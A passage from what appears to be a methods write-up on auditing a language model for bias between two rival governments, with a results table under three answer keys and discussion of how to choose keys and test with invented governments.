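| Independent investigators, physical evidence only | 82% | 60% | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| A's investigators | 88% | 50% | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| B's investigators | 70% | 72% | −0.02 | 0.47 |

The model appears to favour A too much under all three keys, which is stronger evidence than any one key could provide. The size of the excess varies widely between keys. Under A's own key, the excess gap of 0.07 is less than two standard errors from zero, so a reader who trusts A's investigators could reasonably attribute it to chance.

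A government could abuse this approach by submitting an absurd key that marks all its own claims as true. To discourage this, the auditor should require a reason and evidence for every verdict, and show which disputed claims change the result. Physical evidence seems the best basis for the main key, and scoring against the rival keys as well would show how much the result depends on the choice of key. A joint panel would be more useful for agreeing beforehand on what evidence should count, because its members would not yet know which verdicts their rules would produce.

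The test with stated records needs no answer key, because the auditor supplies the records. If the model handles invented governments correctly but shows an excess gap between real ones, either its opinions of those governments are wrong or the answer key is wrong. Giving A and B the same stated record helps show which. If the model still believes A more, the names are affecting its answers, and no dispute over past claims can explain that effect.
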